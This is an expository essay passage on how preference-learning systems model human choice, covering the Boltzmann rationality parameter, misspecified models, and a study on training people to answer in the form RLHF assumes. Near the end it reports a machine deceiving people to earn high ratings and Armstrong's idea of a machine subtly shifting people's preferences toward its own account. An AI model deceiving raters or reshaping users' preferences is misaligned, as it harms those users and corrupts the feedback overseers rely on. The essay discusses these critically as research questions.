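Most working systems use a much simpler *f*. They assume that a person usually picks the option with the higher reward, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. In the standard *Boltzmann* model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*R*(*x*) − *R*(*y*)))).

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. If the woman chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time and the engineer sets β to 1, the machine infers that tea is worth about 2 more than coffee to her. If β is 2, the gap is about 1. If β is −1, the gap is about −2, which means she likes coffee better. The engineer excludes this reading simply by requiring β to be positive.

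A wrong positive value of β does limited harm if the model is otherwise right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it only multiplies the rewards by a constant and leaves the order of preference unchanged. But the size of the rewards matters if the machine also shops for her husband. If he chooses more carelessly than she does and the engineer uses the same β for both, the machine will infer that he cares less about what he drinks.

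A similar mistake can occur when modeling one person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature of a task, because people attend to some features more than others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may watch the cup closely and forget about the laptop on the table. With only one β, the robot might conclude from her inattention that she doesn't mind coffee spilling on her laptop.

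Researchers can also vary β between answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this to give less weight to comparisons that probably reflect a bias. The result depends on another normative assumption about which comparisons count as biased.

Other models allow for people who don't look far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) assumes that a person plans a different number of steps ahead in different situations, but has the same reward function throughout. This would explain Joe's cake as a lapse in planning. That may be correct, but the model assumes that one set of preferences lies behind both his choices, and Hausman and his critics disagreed about that assumption.

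People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human error have usually assumed that a person's policy stays the same. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches a program learn which of four options pays best. When the observer was wrong about how uncertain the program had been at the start, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 choices. The observer also made errors when it used the wrong formula for how the program turned its estimates into choices. More data can therefore correct some wrong assumptions about a learner, but not necessarily all of them.

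*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed model of choice is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but this need not be the agent's own. Similarly, the onlooker gets a ranking from the table robot by counting losses. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models are wrong in most applications.

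A more flexible model is only a partial remedy. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* observes that the more a model allows people's actions to depart from their values, the less the actions reveal about those values. But too rigid a model can be dangerous. *New year, new research agenda post* gives the example of an engineer who assumes that people can't be manipulated. If the machine then deceives people and gets high ratings for doing so, it will conclude that they love being deceived.

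### Changing people to fit the model

If a model of choice doesn't fit people, an engineer can also try to get them to choose the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether this works in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a program on people's judgements about which of two responses or actions is better.

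Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. Two models of these comparisons can predict different preferences. The *partial return* model adds up the points within each path, while the *regret* model measures how far each path falls short of the best possible play.

Suppose the goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 44. One path spends three moves collecting two coins and ends nine moves from the goal. Another spends three moves heading straight for the goal. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, so the partial return model, with β set to 1, predicts that people will choose the coins 88% of the time. But the first path can lead to a total of at most 40, while the second can still reach 44. The regret model therefore predicts that people will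 choose the direct path 98% of the time.

The researchers tried to move people towards one model or the other. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

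| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learner do better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes |
| Display the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes |
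| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (*p* < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the figures worked, but it isn't practical because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training worked within the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, though the control group's choices were already close to the regret model, which left less room to bring choices closer to it.

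In a further experiment, with ten people in each group, the game had tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither of the two new questions moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge paths by how well they turned out, including any luck, but it moved them significantly towards the regret model instead.

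The practical experiments used small groups, and the statistical tests compared individual choices rather than people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the results. Even so, it seems clear that training can change how people answer while the scoring rules stay the same, though the effect of wording is less certain.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. They could check what the learner recovered in their experiment because they had taught everyone the points. The preferences belonged to the participants only in the sense that they had agreed to play by those rules. Nobody can assign the woman a reward function before she goes shopping, so an engineer can't make the same check. If the engineer trains her to judge meals by their immediate results, her answers may fit the machine's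 model better, but they won't show on their own whether she now expresses the same wants in a form the model can use or has started to want different things.

The training also moves part of *f* into the person. A participant who learns to add up points and choose by the total is now choosing with a calculation that was previously only in the machine's model. The table robot changed in the same way when its programmer made it choose by counting wins.

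Answers to the two kinds of question need not conflict, however. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket is a bad decision. Someone can sincerely say both, and a machine can learn from both answers if it records which question she was answering.

In his agenda, Armstrong considers a more drastic kind of influence. People may reject an account of their preferences simply because a machine produced it, so he suggested that, if the account seemed safe, the machine might subtly shift their preferences towards it. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less and rebel more. Even if the woman never discovered it, the machine's account of her would become accurate because she had changed, so its accuracy would be no evidence that the machine had ever known what she wanted.
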